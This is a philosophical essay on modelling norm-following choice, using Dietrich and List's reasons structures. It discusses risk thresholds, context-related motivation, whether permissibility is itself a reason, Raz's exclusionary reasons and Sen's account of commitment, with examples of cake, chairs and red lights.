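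Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three answers and finds problems with each. If any chance of violating a norm rules out an act, almost nothing is permissible. Someone with an absolute duty to keep promises, for example, might break a forgotten promise whatever she does. In Dietrich and List's model, an agent with no permissible option chooses by her other concerns. Oddly, a norm that she treats as more important than everything else would then stop influencing her at all.

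If a norm is decisive only when a violation is certain, it almost never applies, because hardly anything is certain. The utility function m/(1 + m) has this result when the agent maximizes expected value. If doing nothing has a payoff of zero, an act that is 99 per cent likely to be a violation becomes worthwhile once m exceeds 99, but an act that is certain to be one is never worthwhile, however large m is.

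The remaining answer is that the norm is absolute when the probability of a violation is above some threshold, and that below it the consequences count. Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent, and two skiers on separate slopes are each about to kill ten people. Each has an independent 8 per cent chance of being innocent. You may shoot either skier, whether or not you shoot the other. But you may not shoot both, because the chance of killing at least one innocent person would then be 1 − 0.92², or about 15 per cent. This violates a principle that Huemer finds plausible, that two acts are permissible together if each is permissible whether or not you do the other. The cost model avoids the problem because shooting both skiers doubles both the expected benefit and the expected cost.

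Huemer sees the same difficulty in criminal courts. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. A court that required certainty of guilt would never punish anyone, but a court system that requires less will almost certainly punish some innocent people over the years.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, defend the threshold. On their view, a moral constraint protects individuals, so you should ask whether the evidence against each skier is good enough, without adding one skier's chance of innocence to the other's. It follows that if you may shoot either skier, you may shoot both, and that a court system that will foreseeably convict some innocent people does not violate the constraint if the evidence is strong enough in every case. This seems right about the skiers, since neither has a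 complaint about the risk to the other. The view is less helpful when two acts each carry an 8 per cent risk of killing the same innocent person, or when the norm protects nobody in particular, like the rule that you must stop at a red light on an empty road.

Another solution is to apply the absolute norm only to what people intend. A pilot who bombs a military target may be unsure whether civilians will die, but he can be sure that he is not trying to kill them, so even a norm that forbids any risk of a violation would let him act. Huemer reports that Jackson and Smith doubt people can be completely certain of their own intentions, though he thinks counting only conscious intentions could answer this doubt. His more serious objection is that you can intend to harm someone without knowing whether that person is innocent. You certainly intend to shoot the skier, so you still have to decide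 how probable his innocence can be before the norm forbids shooting him.

Perhaps agents may ignore very small chances of violating a norm. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) notes that this would let absolutist theories give enough guidance under risk. It would free the person who worries about forgotten promises. But such a rule is itself a threshold, and small chances can add up to exceed it. If the threshold is 1 per cent, an act with a 0.6 per cent chance of a violation is acceptable, but two such acts together are not.

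A defender of thresholds could also deny that each act is permissible whether or not you do the other. Taking one biscuit may be fine, and taking a second may be greedy only because you took the first, which nobody finds paradoxical. Similarly, shooting one skier might use up the risk you are permitted to take. But the ten people below the other slope could fairly ask why their lives should depend on what you did elsewhere.

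Someone who only wants to describe an agent has a simpler option, which is to include the agent's evidence in the context. Norms often take account of what a person could have known. A guest who takes the last apple because the host has just said there are more in the kitchen is not being rude, even if the host was mistaken. With her evidence included, the guest can tell what is permissible and give it priority without calculating any risk. The norm may still rely on a threshold, and may permit two acts singly but not together. That is a serious objection to a moral theory, but a modeller can describe a person who follows an inconsistent norm as easily as one who follows a consistent norm.

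## Whether such choice can be modelled without context-related motivation

Dietrich and List write that choice which gives priority to permissible options "could not generally be modelled without context-related motivation", meaning that the agent must care about the context or about how an option relates to it. To test this claim, a modeller must describe what the agent cares about using only option properties, such as the size of a piece of cake. The modeller can still let the agent care about different option properties in different contexts.

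### An agent whose concerns never change

Suppose that the agent does care about the same option properties everywhere. An option has its option properties in every context, so the agent perceives it in the same way every time. Let F(x) be the set of listed option properties of x, and let M be the fixed set of salient properties. The agent then always perceives x as F(x) ∩ M, and we can define a preference relation over the options themselves:

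x ≽ y if and only if F(x) ∩ M ≥ F(y) ∩ M

The context K does not appear in this definition, so a single relation must account for all the agent's choices. No single relation fits the polite guest's choices from the plates of three and two pieces. If the guest cares about the same option properties at every party, the modeller cannot explain these choices by listing more properties.

Dietrich and List turn this into a test. By their Theorem 3, fixed concerns with option properties can explain an agent's choices if and only if the choices satisfy three conditions:

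- Axiom 1*: if two options in a context have the same option properties, the agent chooses both or neither.
- Axiom 2*: if two contexts offer the same combinations of option properties, the agent chooses the same combinations in both.
- Axiom 3*: the choices satisfy Richter's condition.

The theorem assumes that if an option on a menu has a twin with the same option properties, there is also a menu with the twin added. The polite guest violates Axiom 3*. Another of Dietrich and List's characters, Chocoholic Coco, violates Axiom 2*. Coco takes any fruit, but if the basket contains a chocolate-covered one, the smell makes him hungry and he takes one of the largest. He would accept either fruit from a basket with a big apple and a small banana. If a big chocolate-covered pear replaces the apple, he accepts only the pear. Yet if size is the only listed option property, the two baskets offer the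 same option properties, since each has one big fruit and one small one.

The claim needs the word "generally" because some norms, such as the vegetarian's, forbid the same options in every context. Containing no meat is an option property, so a diner who always cares about it can follow the norm without caring about the rest of the menu.

Even when a norm refers to the menu, we may be able to explain the choices it produces without context-related motivation. Suppose that manners required guests to take the smallest piece of cake on offer. This property is relational, since the medium piece has it only when the small one is gone. But a guest who follows this rule always chooses as someone who prefers less cake would, so a ranking by size fits the choices of both. The rule against taking the biggest piece is different because a guest who obeys it sometimes takes the medium piece and sometimes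 refuses it in favour of the small one.

### Disliking whichever size is largest

The modeller has more freedom if the agent can care about different option properties in different contexts. For example, the guest who is happy with any piece that manners allow could have an imitator who has no interest in manners. When the largest piece on the plate is big, the imitator cares only about whether a piece is big, and when it is medium, he cares only about whether a piece is medium. He ranks the empty bundle above both {big} and {medium}, and he is indifferent between options he perceives as the same bundle.

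| Menu | Salient property | How the imitator perceives the pieces | What he may take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big, medium, small | "Big" | Big {big}, medium and small ∅ | Medium or small |
| Medium, small | "Medium" | Medium {medium}, small ∅ | Small |

These are the same choices the polite guest makes. The imitator's ranking of bundles stays the same, and he cares only about option properties. Under the invariance constraint, his concerns can change only if the two menus differ in some listed context property, so the modeller has to list "the largest size on offer is big" and "the largest size on offer is medium". These properties affect what the imitator cares about, but he does not care about them, so his motivation is context-variant but not context-related.

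Dietrich and List use models of this kind for reference-dependent choice, in which an agent compares the options with a reference point such as the status quo or the average on offer. Suppose a shopper always buys the wine whose price is closest to the average on the shelf. She may care about closeness to the average, which is a relational property. Or she may care about closeness to $12 when the average is $12 and closeness to $20 when it is $20, which are properties of the bottle alone. Dietrich and List suggest that her behaviour is sophisticated on the first explanation and less than fully rational on the second. Which explanation is right depends on whether she cares about the relational property or the shop influences her without her noticing.

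The second kind of explanation leaves out the polite guest's manners. The imitator, who makes the same choices, has no objection to taking the largest piece of cake. He stops wanting the medium piece whenever the large one is removed, and would want it again if the large one were returned.

An imitator is also suspiciously easy to build. If every option has an option property of its own and the context properties distinguish the menus, a modeller can have the agent dislike, in each context, exactly the options he does not choose. This works for the diner who switches from apple pie to brownies on hearing about the crème caramel. In the model, he cares only about avoiding brownies on the short menu, and only about avoiding pie and crème caramel on the long one. The fact that an imitator matches the polite guest's choices is therefore very weak evidence that anyone thinks like the imitator.

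The example also causes trouble for the classification of moral theories. Dietrich and List call a theory consequentialist if only option properties matter, and structurally relativist if different properties matter in different contexts. A code of manners modelled on the imitator would condemn big pieces at one party and medium pieces at the next. It would be both relativist and consequentialist, even though it gives the same verdicts as a standard example of a non-consequentialist norm. A theory can meet the definition of consequentialism even if the menu determines which option properties matter, because the definition concerns only the kind of property that matters.

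### Two identical chairs

No imitator of this sort can succeed if the permissible and impermissible options have the same option properties. Suppose you arrive at a dinner and find two identical chairs. The host has reserved the left one for someone else, for this evening only. You would be equally comfortable in either, and nobody would ask you to move, but you take the right one because the left one is reserved.

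Whatever option properties M(K) contains this evening, the two chairs share them:

F(left) ∩ M(K) = F(right) ∩ M(K)

If you cared only about option properties, you would perceive the chairs as the same bundle, and the choice rule would select both or neither. Your choice of only the right chair violates Axiom 1*. The argument concerns a single evening, so it holds however much your concerns vary from one evening to another.

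A relational property easily solves the problem. Tonight the left chair has the property "reserved" and the right chair doesn't, though the left chair may lack it tomorrow. If this property is salient, you perceive the left chair as {reserved} and the right one as the empty bundle, which you rank higher.

Dietrich and List note that Polite Pauline also violates Axiom 1*. From a basket of two small apples and one small banana, she takes an apple and refuses the banana, although all three are small. If the list of properties includes kinds of fruit, a modeller can explain her choice by saying that this basket puts her off bananas. The chair example cannot be explained this way as long as no listed option property distinguishes the chairs.

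Reversals between two contexts can also rule out an imitator. The professor votes for the reform after a proper procedure and against it after a breach. Suppose "reform" is the only listed option property and she cares about it in both contexts. She then perceives the two options as {reform} and the empty bundle. Her first vote requires {reform} to rank higher and her second requires it to rank lower, so no single ranking fits both votes. If she stops caring about reform in one of the contexts, she becomes indifferent between the options there. But if the list also includes "keeps the status quo", an imitator is available again, because she can care only about getting a reform in one context and only about keeping the status quo in the other.

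Dietrich and List's Theorem 5 gives general conditions under which concerns with option properties, possibly different ones in different contexts, can explain an agent's choices. The choices must satisfy Axiom 1*, Axiom 2** and the version of Richter's condition for bundles. If two contexts offer the same combinations of option properties, and all these properties affect the agent's choices in both contexts, Axiom 2** requires the agent to choose the same combinations in both. The professor violates this axiom when "reform" is the only option property.

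The theorem covers only sets of contexts that Dietrich and List call diverse. Diversity requires, among other things, that whenever a context offers two bundles of properties, some context offers only those two. The imitator's cake menus fail this requirement. On the plate of three, the bundles of the medium and small pieces both include "the largest size on offer is big". No plate could offer only these two bundles, because its largest piece would have to be big, yet it would have no big piece. Theorem 5 therefore doesn't settle the cake case, but the argument about the chairs doesn't depend on diversity.

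"Reserved" belongs in the description of a chair with a brass plaque that reserves it permanently for the club's founder, since the chair then has that property in every context. The case for including it is weaker when the reservation lasts one evening, because Dietrich and List would count such a reservation as part of the context. The modeller can still count "left chair, reserved" and "left chair, free" as two options, as in the redescriptions of the cake. You would then care only about properties of the redescribed options, but the modeller would still have to look at the evening's arrangements to know which of them was available. The redescription therefore moves your concern with the context into the option without removing it.

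A better reply is to count "being the left chair" and "being the right chair" as option properties. Like "being this option", they explain little, but Dietrich and List's framework allows them. The chairs then differ in their option properties, so an imitator can dislike the left chair tonight and the right chair tomorrow. If there were ten chairs and the host reserved a different one each evening, this model would need ten properties for the chairs and ten context properties to determine which chair the imitator dislikes. A model with context-related motivation needs only the property "reserved". Whether permissibility requires context-related motivation therefore depends on which option properties the modeller may use. In the chair example, it does if the modeller excludes properties such as "being this very chair", which seems reasonable when they only serve to make the model fit.

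### Removing changes in what the agent cares about

Instead of avoiding context-related motivation, a modeller can always avoid changes in what an agent cares about. Dietrich and List state in Proposition 3 that for every reasons structure, there is another that yields the same choices and in which the salient properties never change.

Coco illustrates the method. In the most natural model of him, he cares about size when there is chocolate in the basket and about nothing when there is none. In the rewritten model, he always cares about "big", "medium", "small" and "chocolate-offering". He is indifferent among all bundles that lack "chocolate-offering", and prefers larger fruit when the bundles include it. His choices are the same in both models, but in the second he cares about a context property.

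In the general construction, every property that was salient in at least one context becomes salient in all contexts, as do all the listed context properties. Every perceived bundle then includes a label for the kind of context it comes from. The new ranking compares two bundles with the same label as the original agent would have compared them in that kind of context. Options on the same menu always have the same label, so the agent makes the same choices. The construction needs the invariance constraint, which guarantees that the label determines what the original agent cared about.

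The imitator's choices at the cake plate can be redescribed in this way too. He perceives the medium piece as {medium, largest size is big} on the plate of three and as {medium, largest size is medium} on the plate of two. On each plate, the small piece has the same property about the largest size as the medium piece. He is indifferent between the two pieces on the plate of three and prefers the small one on the plate of two. His concerns are now constant across the plates, but only because they include what else is on the plate.

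The two kinds of context-dependence are therefore not interchangeable. A modeller can always do without variation in what the agent cares about, but cannot always do without a concern with the context:

| What the agent may care about | Vegetarian diner | Polite guest and cake | Reserved chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same option properties everywhere | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Option properties that vary with the context | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
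| The same properties everywhere, including relational and context properties | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The table assumes that the list of option properties includes nothing that separates the two chairs.

It also follows that observed choices alone can never prove that an agent's concerns change, because a reasons structure with constant concerns can explain any choices that a reasons structure can explain at all. William, who seems to forget his manners when he smells chocolate, might always care about both manners and chocolate, but rank politeness as important only when there is no chocolate around. Dietrich and List argue that the difference still matters, since the two explanations can lead to different predictions.

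### Choosing between equivalent explanations

The polite guest's choices now have three explanations: a concern with politeness, the imitator's changing dislikes, and the rewritten imitator's fixed concern with sizes and plates. Dietrich and List's criteria of parsimony, observable difference and evidence other than choices can help us decide between them.

A parsimonious model should have few salient properties, change them as little as possible, and rank few bundles. The politeness model does well on all three criteria, since it needs one salient property, which never changes, and ranks only two bundles, {polite} and the empty one. The imitator also cares about one property at a time, but that property changes, and the two menus already require him to rank three bundles. The rewritten imitator has constant concerns, but many of them. The most parsimonious model is not always so clear. For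 Coco, the modeller has to choose between a small set of concerns that changes and a larger set that does not.

The second criterion counts a property as salient only if it makes a difference to choices. To apply it, the modeller has to compare contexts with the same context properties. Dietrich and List point out that someone who prefers moisturizer to sunscreen on a cloudy day may still care about protection from ultraviolet light when it is sunny.

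If this criterion is applied too strictly, it can exclude every explanation, as an example from Dietrich and List's earlier draft shows. Suppose every candidate for office is either experienced or young, and none is both. A voter supports the experienced candidates in one election and the young ones in another. She may have cared only about experience the first time and only about youth the second time. But her votes don't show whether she was voting for experience or against youth, so if a model treats every property that might have made the difference as salient, it must include both properties in both elections. She then perceives each candidate as either {experienced} or {young}. The first bundle must rank higher in one election and the second in the other, so no single ranking fits both. An explanation exists, but her votes don't provide enough evidence to construct it this way.

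Besides choices, the evidence includes what people say and how their brains respond to particular properties. Dietrich and List suggest that people may know what they care about in a given situation better than they know what caused them to care about it.

If this is right, the polite guest and the imitator should give different answers when asked why they left the medium piece. The polite guest would say that taking it would have been greedy. The imitator would say that he didn't fancy a medium piece, and might not know that the absence of the big one had affected him. These answers aren't conclusive, since "I was being polite" is a flattering thing to say about oneself. But an explanation that the person would recognize has an advantage over one they would find baffling.

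### A huge piece on the plate

Explanations that fit the same observed choices may also lead to different predictions about choices not yet observed. Suppose a host has seen the guest choose only from the plate of three and the plate of two, and now offers a huge piece alongside the big, medium and small ones.

To make predictions, Dietrich and List start with a reasons structure that explains the observed choices. They keep its ranking of bundles and extend its salience function to new contexts. They define three predictors, which differ in how closely a new context must resemble the old ones:

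- The cautious predictor covers a new context only if it offers exactly the same full bundles of listed properties as some observed context.
- The semi-courageous predictor requires the new context to have the same context properties as an observed one, which settles what the agent cares about. The bundles that the agent perceives must also be the same as in some observed context, though this may be a different one.
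- The courageous predictor relaxes the condition on context properties. Only those that affect what the agent cares about, according to the model, have to match. The perceived bundles must still be the same as in an observed context.

To apply them to the guest, suppose the list contains the sizes, "iced", "polite to take" and the context properties giving the largest size on offer. Suppose also that all the cake so far has been plain. In the politeness model, the guest cares only whether a piece is polite to take.

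| New plate | Cautious | Semi-courageous | Courageous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon cake in the same three sizes | Predicts | Predicts | Predicts |
| The same three sizes, with the big piece iced | Silent | Predicts | Predicts |
| Huge, big, medium and small | Silent | Silent | Predicts |

Flavour is not on the list, so the lemon cake offers the same full bundles as before. The icing creates a new full bundle, but the guest does not care about icing and perceives the pieces as before. The huge piece changes a context property, the largest size on offer, so the semi-courageous predictor does not apply. But no context property affects what the guest cares about in the politeness model, so the courageous predictor still applies. The guest perceives the huge piece as the empty bundle and the other three as {polite}. Both bundles are familiar, and the model predicts that she may take any piece except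 the huge one.

The imitator's model gives no prediction here. What he cares about depends on whether the largest size is big or medium, and on the new plate it is neither. The observed choices therefore do not determine which property becomes salient. Even if they did, his ranking would not yet cover the bundle {huge}.

A modeller might base the imitator's changing dislikes on a different context property, namely whether a big piece is on offer. This fits the two observed menus equally well, since only the plate of three has a big piece. It also makes a prediction for the new plate, but a bad one. Because that plate has a big piece, the imitator would dislike big pieces and avoid the big one, but would be willing to take the huge one.

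The imitator's separate dislikes of big and medium pieces don't support repairing the model by assuming that he will dislike huge pieces when the largest piece is huge. Most people would probably extend the pattern in this way, but the pattern is that he avoids the largest piece on offer, and the imitation was supposed to do without that relational property.

The politeness model's prediction is simple partly because this guest cares only about manners. A polite guest with a sweet tooth also cares about size, and nobody has yet seen her choose when a big piece was polite to take. The bundle {big, polite} is new, so even the courageous predictor makes no prediction about her choice in that case. To predict that she takes the big piece, the modeller has to assume that she will still give priority to politeness and that her preference for larger polite pieces extends beyond the medium one. These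 assumptions are modest, but they go beyond the ranking inferred from her earlier choices.

Predictions from the politeness model can also be wrong. Dietrich and List's Theorem 2 gives conditions under which each predictor is accurate. The cautious predictor is accurate if some reasons structure explains the agent's choices in all contexts, old and new. The semi-courageous predictor is accurate if an extension of the structure inferred from the old choices explains the new ones. The courageous predictor is accurate if, in addition, no further context property affects what the agent cares about.

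The last condition might fail at the party with the huge piece, because the sight of so much cake might make the guest forget her manners, just as the smell of chocolate makes William forget his. The host could not have learned this from plates on which the largest piece was only big. Dietrich and List make the same point about luxury goods, which may change what people care about in ways that can't be seen in records of ordinary shopping. Observing more parties, and more varied ones, would make such a surprise less likely.

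## Whether being permissible is itself a reason

In the politeness model, a guest passes over the biggest piece of cake because taking it would be rude. Dietrich and List describe their theory of reasons as primarily positive, meaning it deals mainly with what moves people and only secondarily with what ought to move them. A modeller can therefore say that permissibility moves the guest without deciding whether it is a good reason. Many moral philosophers think it isn't. They think the guest's real reason is something like leaving enough for the others, and "it would be rude" only sums this up.

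### The redundancy objection

Suppose it would be wrong to cut across your neighbour's new lawn because you would ruin the grass. The damage is a reason to walk round. According to the redundancy objection, the wrongness is not a further reason, since crossing is wrong only because of reasons like the damage. T. M. Scanlon made the best-known argument of this form in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He held that being valuable "passes the buck" to the properties that make something valuable, which provide the reasons to care about it, and is not itself such a reason. Howard (2021), in *Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right*, explains the idea by comparing rightness to tallness, which is a matter of having a lot of height but has no height itself. Rightness may likewise measure how strongly moral reasons support an act without being one of those reasons.

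A modeller who ignores the objection risks counting the same thing twice. Suppose your convenience counts 5 in favour of crossing the lawn and the damage counts 4 against. You cross, since 5 − 4 = 1. If the modeller adds "wrong" as a separate property that counts 3 against, you walk round, since 5 − 4 − 3 = −2. But if crossing is wrong only because of the damage, the second sum includes the damage twice.

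Double counting of this kind requires weights. A reasons structure ranks whole bundles, so if "damaging" and "wrong" always occur together, it can rank {convenient, damaging, wrong} where it ranked {convenient, damaging} before "wrong" was added. Even with weights, no one could detect the mistake from your choices, because weights of 4 for the damage and 3 for the wrongness lead to the same choices as a single weight of 7 for the damage.

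Johnson King (2018), in *Trying to Act Rightly*, replies that the objection would rule out too many other reasons. A salad may be healthy partly because it contains vegetables, and both facts seem to be reasons to eat it. An act may be fair because it gives most to those in greatest need, so if wrongness is redundant as a reason, fairness should be too. On her proposed view, "share the weight", one reason can partly constitute another. In the lawn example, this suggests that the damage and the wrongness share the weight of 4. Wrongness would then never change the total, but someone who walked round because crossing would be wrong would still have acted for a genuine reason.

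She also imagines you facing an unmarked red button. Someone you know to be all-knowing and good tells you that morality requires you to press it, then vanishes before explaining why. You now seem to have a reason to press the button, though you have learned only that pressing it is right. A defender of the redundancy objection can answer that you have learned there is some reason to press it, but not what that reason is. On either reading, a model of your choice has to include rightness, because you know nothing else about the button. A guest abroad is in the same position if a friend tells them only that a certain dish would be rude to take.

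### Answering to other people

Darwall (2010), in *But It Would Be Wrong*, argues that an act's wrongness is a reason against it beyond the damage it does. On his account, moral obligations are demands that people may legitimately make of one another, and we hold each other to them through attitudes such as blame and guilt. The damage to the lawn is a ground for such a demand. But if you cross anyway, you also defy the demand and disrespect other people's authority to make it. That disrespect is separate from the damage, so if he is right, the extra 3 in the sum is correct.

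Darwall calls a reason second-personal if its validity depends on relations of authority and accountability between people. In his best-known example, you are standing on someone's foot. Anyone could point out that the pain is a reason to move, but the person you are standing on can also demand that you move.

In a later lecture, *What Are Moral Reasons?*, Darwall (2017) adds that there is never sufficient reason to do what is wrong, all things considered. We may blame someone who does wrong without an excuse, but we cannot coherently blame them while accepting that they had sufficient reason to do it. This supports giving permissibility absolute priority, at least for moral norms, partly because Darwall lets other reasons affect what counts as wrong. If helping a stranger would require a great sacrifice, you may have no obligation to help, so there is no obligation for the sacrifice to outweigh.

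*Compunction, Buck-Passing, and Moral Reasons*, a reply to Darwall, argues that Darwall does not justify treating reasons for blame differently from reasons for action. He holds that our reasons to blame someone are the features that make the act wrong, but that our reasons not to act include the wrongness itself. The reply points out that compunction, like blame, is an attitude through which we hold people to account. The thought seems to be that compunction is what holds a person back. If the damage you would do to a lawn is enough to justify your compunction about crossing it, it is hard to see why your reasons for staying off it should also include the wrongness of crossing.

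### The fetishism charge

Michael Smith made a different complaint in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Good people, he wrote, care directly about honesty, justice and how their friends and children fare. To care only about doing what is right, whatever that turns out to be, is "a fetish or moral vice". As Howard explains, Smith was drawing on Bernard Williams's discussion of a man who can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning. The fact that his wife is drowning should be enough to move him, and if he also needs the thought that morality permits him to save her, he has, in Williams's phrase, one thought too many.

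An agent for whom permissibility is the only salient property fits Smith's description well. This agent is indifferent between two permissible acts even if one of them would help a friend. But a reasons structure can make both permissibility and the friend's welfare salient, and Smith's charge has much less force against someone who cares about both.

Johnson King defends wanting to do what is right for its own sake. She argues that critics are wrong to compare someone who wants to act rightly but believes a pernicious moral theory with someone who cares about fairness and knows what is fair. The two differ in their beliefs and conduct as well as their motives. A person devoted to fairness can be just as mistaken about what fairness requires, and will then act unfairly. She also doubts that the features that make acts right deserve special treatment, because fairness depends on further facts,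 such as who needs what.

She adds that people who have no idea that they are acting rightly do the right thing by accident, even if they act because of the features that make it right. Suppose a guest leaves the biggest piece simply because she likes others to have it. In a country where refusing the biggest piece insults the host, she would be rude without noticing, whereas a guest who cared about manners would try to find out the custom. Coates (2021), in *Moral Worth and Accidentally Right Actions*, appeals to conditional reasons to argue that people who act on what makes an act right do not do the right thing by accident. Isserow (2019), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, finds a difficulty for both sides. If an act is non-accidental only when the agent would also have acted well in other circumstances, the agent's credit for it depends on things she never did.

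Howard suggests a compromise, in which a person wants to do acts of the right kind because of the features that make them right, without thinking of them as right. In a reasons structure, this person would care about the norm's grounds and rank them as the norm does. Her choices would match those of someone who cares about permissibility, although permissibility is not salient for her. Choosing this way requires a good understanding of the norm, which the guest abroad does not have.

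### What permissibility leaves open

Kantians such as Barbara Herman allow duty to serve as a limit on what people do from other motives. On this view, the husband in Williams's example can act out of love when he saves his wife rather than a stranger. Permissibility would affect his choice only if saving her required something like pushing the stranger out of a lifeboat.

In the formal models, permissibility counts against forbidden options but does not favour one permitted option over another. The fact that you may watch television this evening is hardly a reason to watch it. Strictly, then, the reason is an option's impermissibility, which counts against choosing it. A ranking cannot show whether permissibility counts for an option or impermissibility counts against it, because placing {permissible} above the empty bundle leads to the same choices as placing the empty bundle above {forbidden}.

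### Law and exclusion

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that rules do more than add a reason to be weighed against others. On his account, a legitimate authority's directive gives people a reason that does not depend on its content. Within limits, if the authority had told them to do something else, they would have had a reason to do that instead. The directive also gives them what he called an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), he describes a soldier whose officer orders him to take a tradesman's van. The soldier admits there may be good reasons to refuse, but thinks it is not for him to act on them.

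Raz's account also avoids double counting. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that a directive replaces the reasons it was meant to reflect. A driver who treated the legal duty to stop as a further reason, on top of the danger it was designed to prevent, would count the danger twice.

To see how exclusion differs from weighing, suppose a driver at a red light gives legality a weight of 3. She is in a hurry, and her passenger needs medical help. The law excludes her hurry as a reason to drive on, but not her passenger's health.

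| Reasons for driving on | Weighing everything | Absolute priority for legality | Excluding hurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurry 10 | Drives on | Waits | Waits |
| Hurry 2, sprained ankle 2 | Drives on | Waits | Waits |
| Hurry 2, life-threatening injury 100 | Drives on | Waits | Drives on |

In the middle row, the driver does not run the light, because the passenger's ankle alone does not outweigh the law and exclusion prevents the driver's hurry from being added to it. If she instead followed a strict order of priority, with the passenger's health first, the law second and hurry last, she would run the light for the ankle.

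Dietrich and List's salience function seems the best place to represent exclusion, because exclusion removes reasons, whereas the constraint model removes options. While the legal duty is in force, "quick" is not among the properties the driver cares about, but it becomes salient again if the city withdraws the duty. Even under the duty, she may notice that driving on would be quicker. Raz's exclusion likewise limits which reasons people act on, and does not forbid them to think about the excluded ones.

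The fit is imperfect. If the driver could also turn legally into a faster street, a salience function without "quick" would make her indifferent between turning and waiting. The modeller can solve this by replacing "quick" with the relational property "quick by lawful means". Her choices alone also cannot prove that she excludes anything, since a reasons structure with constant concerns can always reproduce the same choices.

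Raz did not think that every law gives such reasons. On his view, an authority is normally legitimate if people would follow the reasons that apply to them better by obeying it than by judging for themselves. A driver who can see for miles across a desert may not do better by obeying a red light, and Raz denied that there is a general obligation to obey the law. So in some places the law-abiding driver may be acting on a reason she does not have.

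### Manners

The rules of etiquette are harder to explain in this way, because nobody has the authority to issue them. The philosopher Philippa Foot pointed out in 1972 that these rules apply to people whether or not they care about them, but that it does not follow that anyone has a reason to obey. Darwall agrees. It may be trivially true that you ought to follow the rules from the point of view of etiquette, but whether you have any real reason to can still be an open question.

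Some manners have an obvious point, such as the rule against taking the biggest piece, which leaves less for everyone else. The redundancy objection applies directly to that rule. Other rules, such as which hand should hold the fork, are arbitrary, but the convention itself can create a reason to follow them because people who know it may take a breach as a sign of disrespect. That reason disappears if nobody at the table knows the convention, whereas a duty to stop on an empty road does not depend on anyone taking offence.

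Exclusion can still describe how well-mannered people think. When deciding whether to take the last biscuit, a guest might disregard her own appetite but not a diabetic friend's need for sugar. She would then leave the biscuit however hungry she was, but take it at once if her friend needed it.

### A norm's grounds and an agent's motive

The reasons for having a norm can differ in kind from the reasons that lead people to follow it. Suppose drivers who run a red light because the road looks empty save half a minute each time, but once in 100,000 times they kill a cyclist they had not seen. Drivers would save about 833 hours for every cyclist killed. A legislator who cares only about consequences could reasonably forbid the practice. A driver who then stops because the law requires it is motivated by legality, although the law is justified entirely by consequences.

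Darwall notes that the most common forms of rule utilitarianism judge acts by rules, and judge the rules by what would happen if people accepted them as binding. People who accept a rule as binding, such as the rule to stop at red lights, do not recalculate its benefits each time it applies.

The difference can arise even under act utilitarianism, which permits an act only if no available alternative produces more welfare. One person might care about welfare and another only about acting permissibly. If both know the facts, they make the same choices, and ranking acts by welfare fits the choices of both. But the second person cares about a relational property, because whether an act is permissible depends on the alternatives. Conversely, Kant's shopkeeper does his duty for the sake of its consequences, treating his customers honestly only because a reputation for honesty is good for business.

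Darwall argues that consequences are the wrong kind of ground for an obligation, since the usefulness of blaming people does not give us the standing to blame them. In *Morality, Accountability and the Wrong Kind of Reasons*, Lott (2016) replies that this argument fails against indirect consequentialism, which evaluates practices instead of single acts. According to Lott, Darwall confuses being right to establish a practice with having a right to establish it. If Lott is correct, drivers may be accountable to one another for obeying a rule whose only justification is the number of lives it saves.

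### Commitment and one's own goals

Sen's 1977 essay *Rational Fools* distinguishes sympathy from commitment. Your concern about torture is sympathy if hearing about it makes you feel sick, and commitment if hearing about it leaves you no worse off but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it. Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large and a small apple. The first boy lets the second choose, and is upset when he takes the large one. When the first boy says he would have taken the small one himself, the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since that is the apple he got. The first boy's annoyance suggests that he would have taken the small apple out of commitment, while preferring the large one.

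Sen goes further in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), holding that people can follow rules of behaviour that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even when those goals include the good of others. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he imagines an airline passenger who lowers the window blind out of politeness so that a neighbour can play a computer game, even though the passenger thinks the game is a waste of time.

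Philip Pettit replied in *Construing Sen on Commitment* (2005). He accepts that commitments can change people's goals, but finds it hard to see how someone could act intentionally without serving any goal of their own. When the passenger reaches for the blind, the passenger must be trying to bring something about, even if only that the neighbour can see the screen. Otherwise it is unclear why the act is the passenger's own.

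Pettit's reply fits a common assumption in economics. Culp and Schumacher (2011), in *Reciprocity in Economic Games*, observe that economists who explain why people return favours always begin with a desire, such as a desire for equal payoffs, for esteem or for a good opinion of oneself. Culp and Schumacher suggest a Kantian alternative, in which people can act on reasons that do not come from a desire. A reasons structure is compatible with both views, since it records which properties an agent cares about without specifying whether a desire explains why the agent cares about them.

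Whether Pettit is right depends on what counts as a goal. If a goal is anything a person tries to do, he is clearly right, because the passenger is trying to be polite. But a goal is often a state of affairs that a person wants to promote, and politeness need not be a goal in that sense. Someone whose goal was to minimize their own rudeness would be rude today to avoid being rude twice next week, but a person committed to good manners might refuse. Pettit distinguishes between promoting a value and honouring it, and the refusal seems to be a case of honouring. A modeller could still give this person the goal of not being rude now, but that goal would be almost the same as a self-imposed constraint.

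Schmid (2009), in *Beyond self-goal choice*, uses joint action to defend Sen. When two people carry a piano upstairs, the goal belongs to them jointly, and each does a part that makes sense only in light of that goal. Pettit could answer that each must also want the pair to succeed. Schmid's point is harder to dismiss if one of them would happily have left the piano in the hall and lifts only because they agreed to move it.

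## What experiments show about acting on norms

Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* gives four possible explanations for why you might take a plain chair at a garden party and leave the most comfortable one for somebody else. You may want people to think of you as considerate, which could be useful later. You may think it morally wrong to grab the best chair. You may expect to feel uncomfortable taking it, perhaps because of the looks you would get. Or you may follow the established rule of good behaviour out of habit, without thinking about any of this.

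The explanations differ in what would change your mind:

| Explanation | What would remove your reason for declining | Is permissibility your motive? |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Nobody could ever find out | No |
| Moral commitment | Taking the chair became permissible | Yes |
| Discomfort at the time | You could take it without feeling awkward | Only if the discomfort is guilt |
| Habitual rule-following | Something made you stop and think | Only if you follow the rule because it is the rule |

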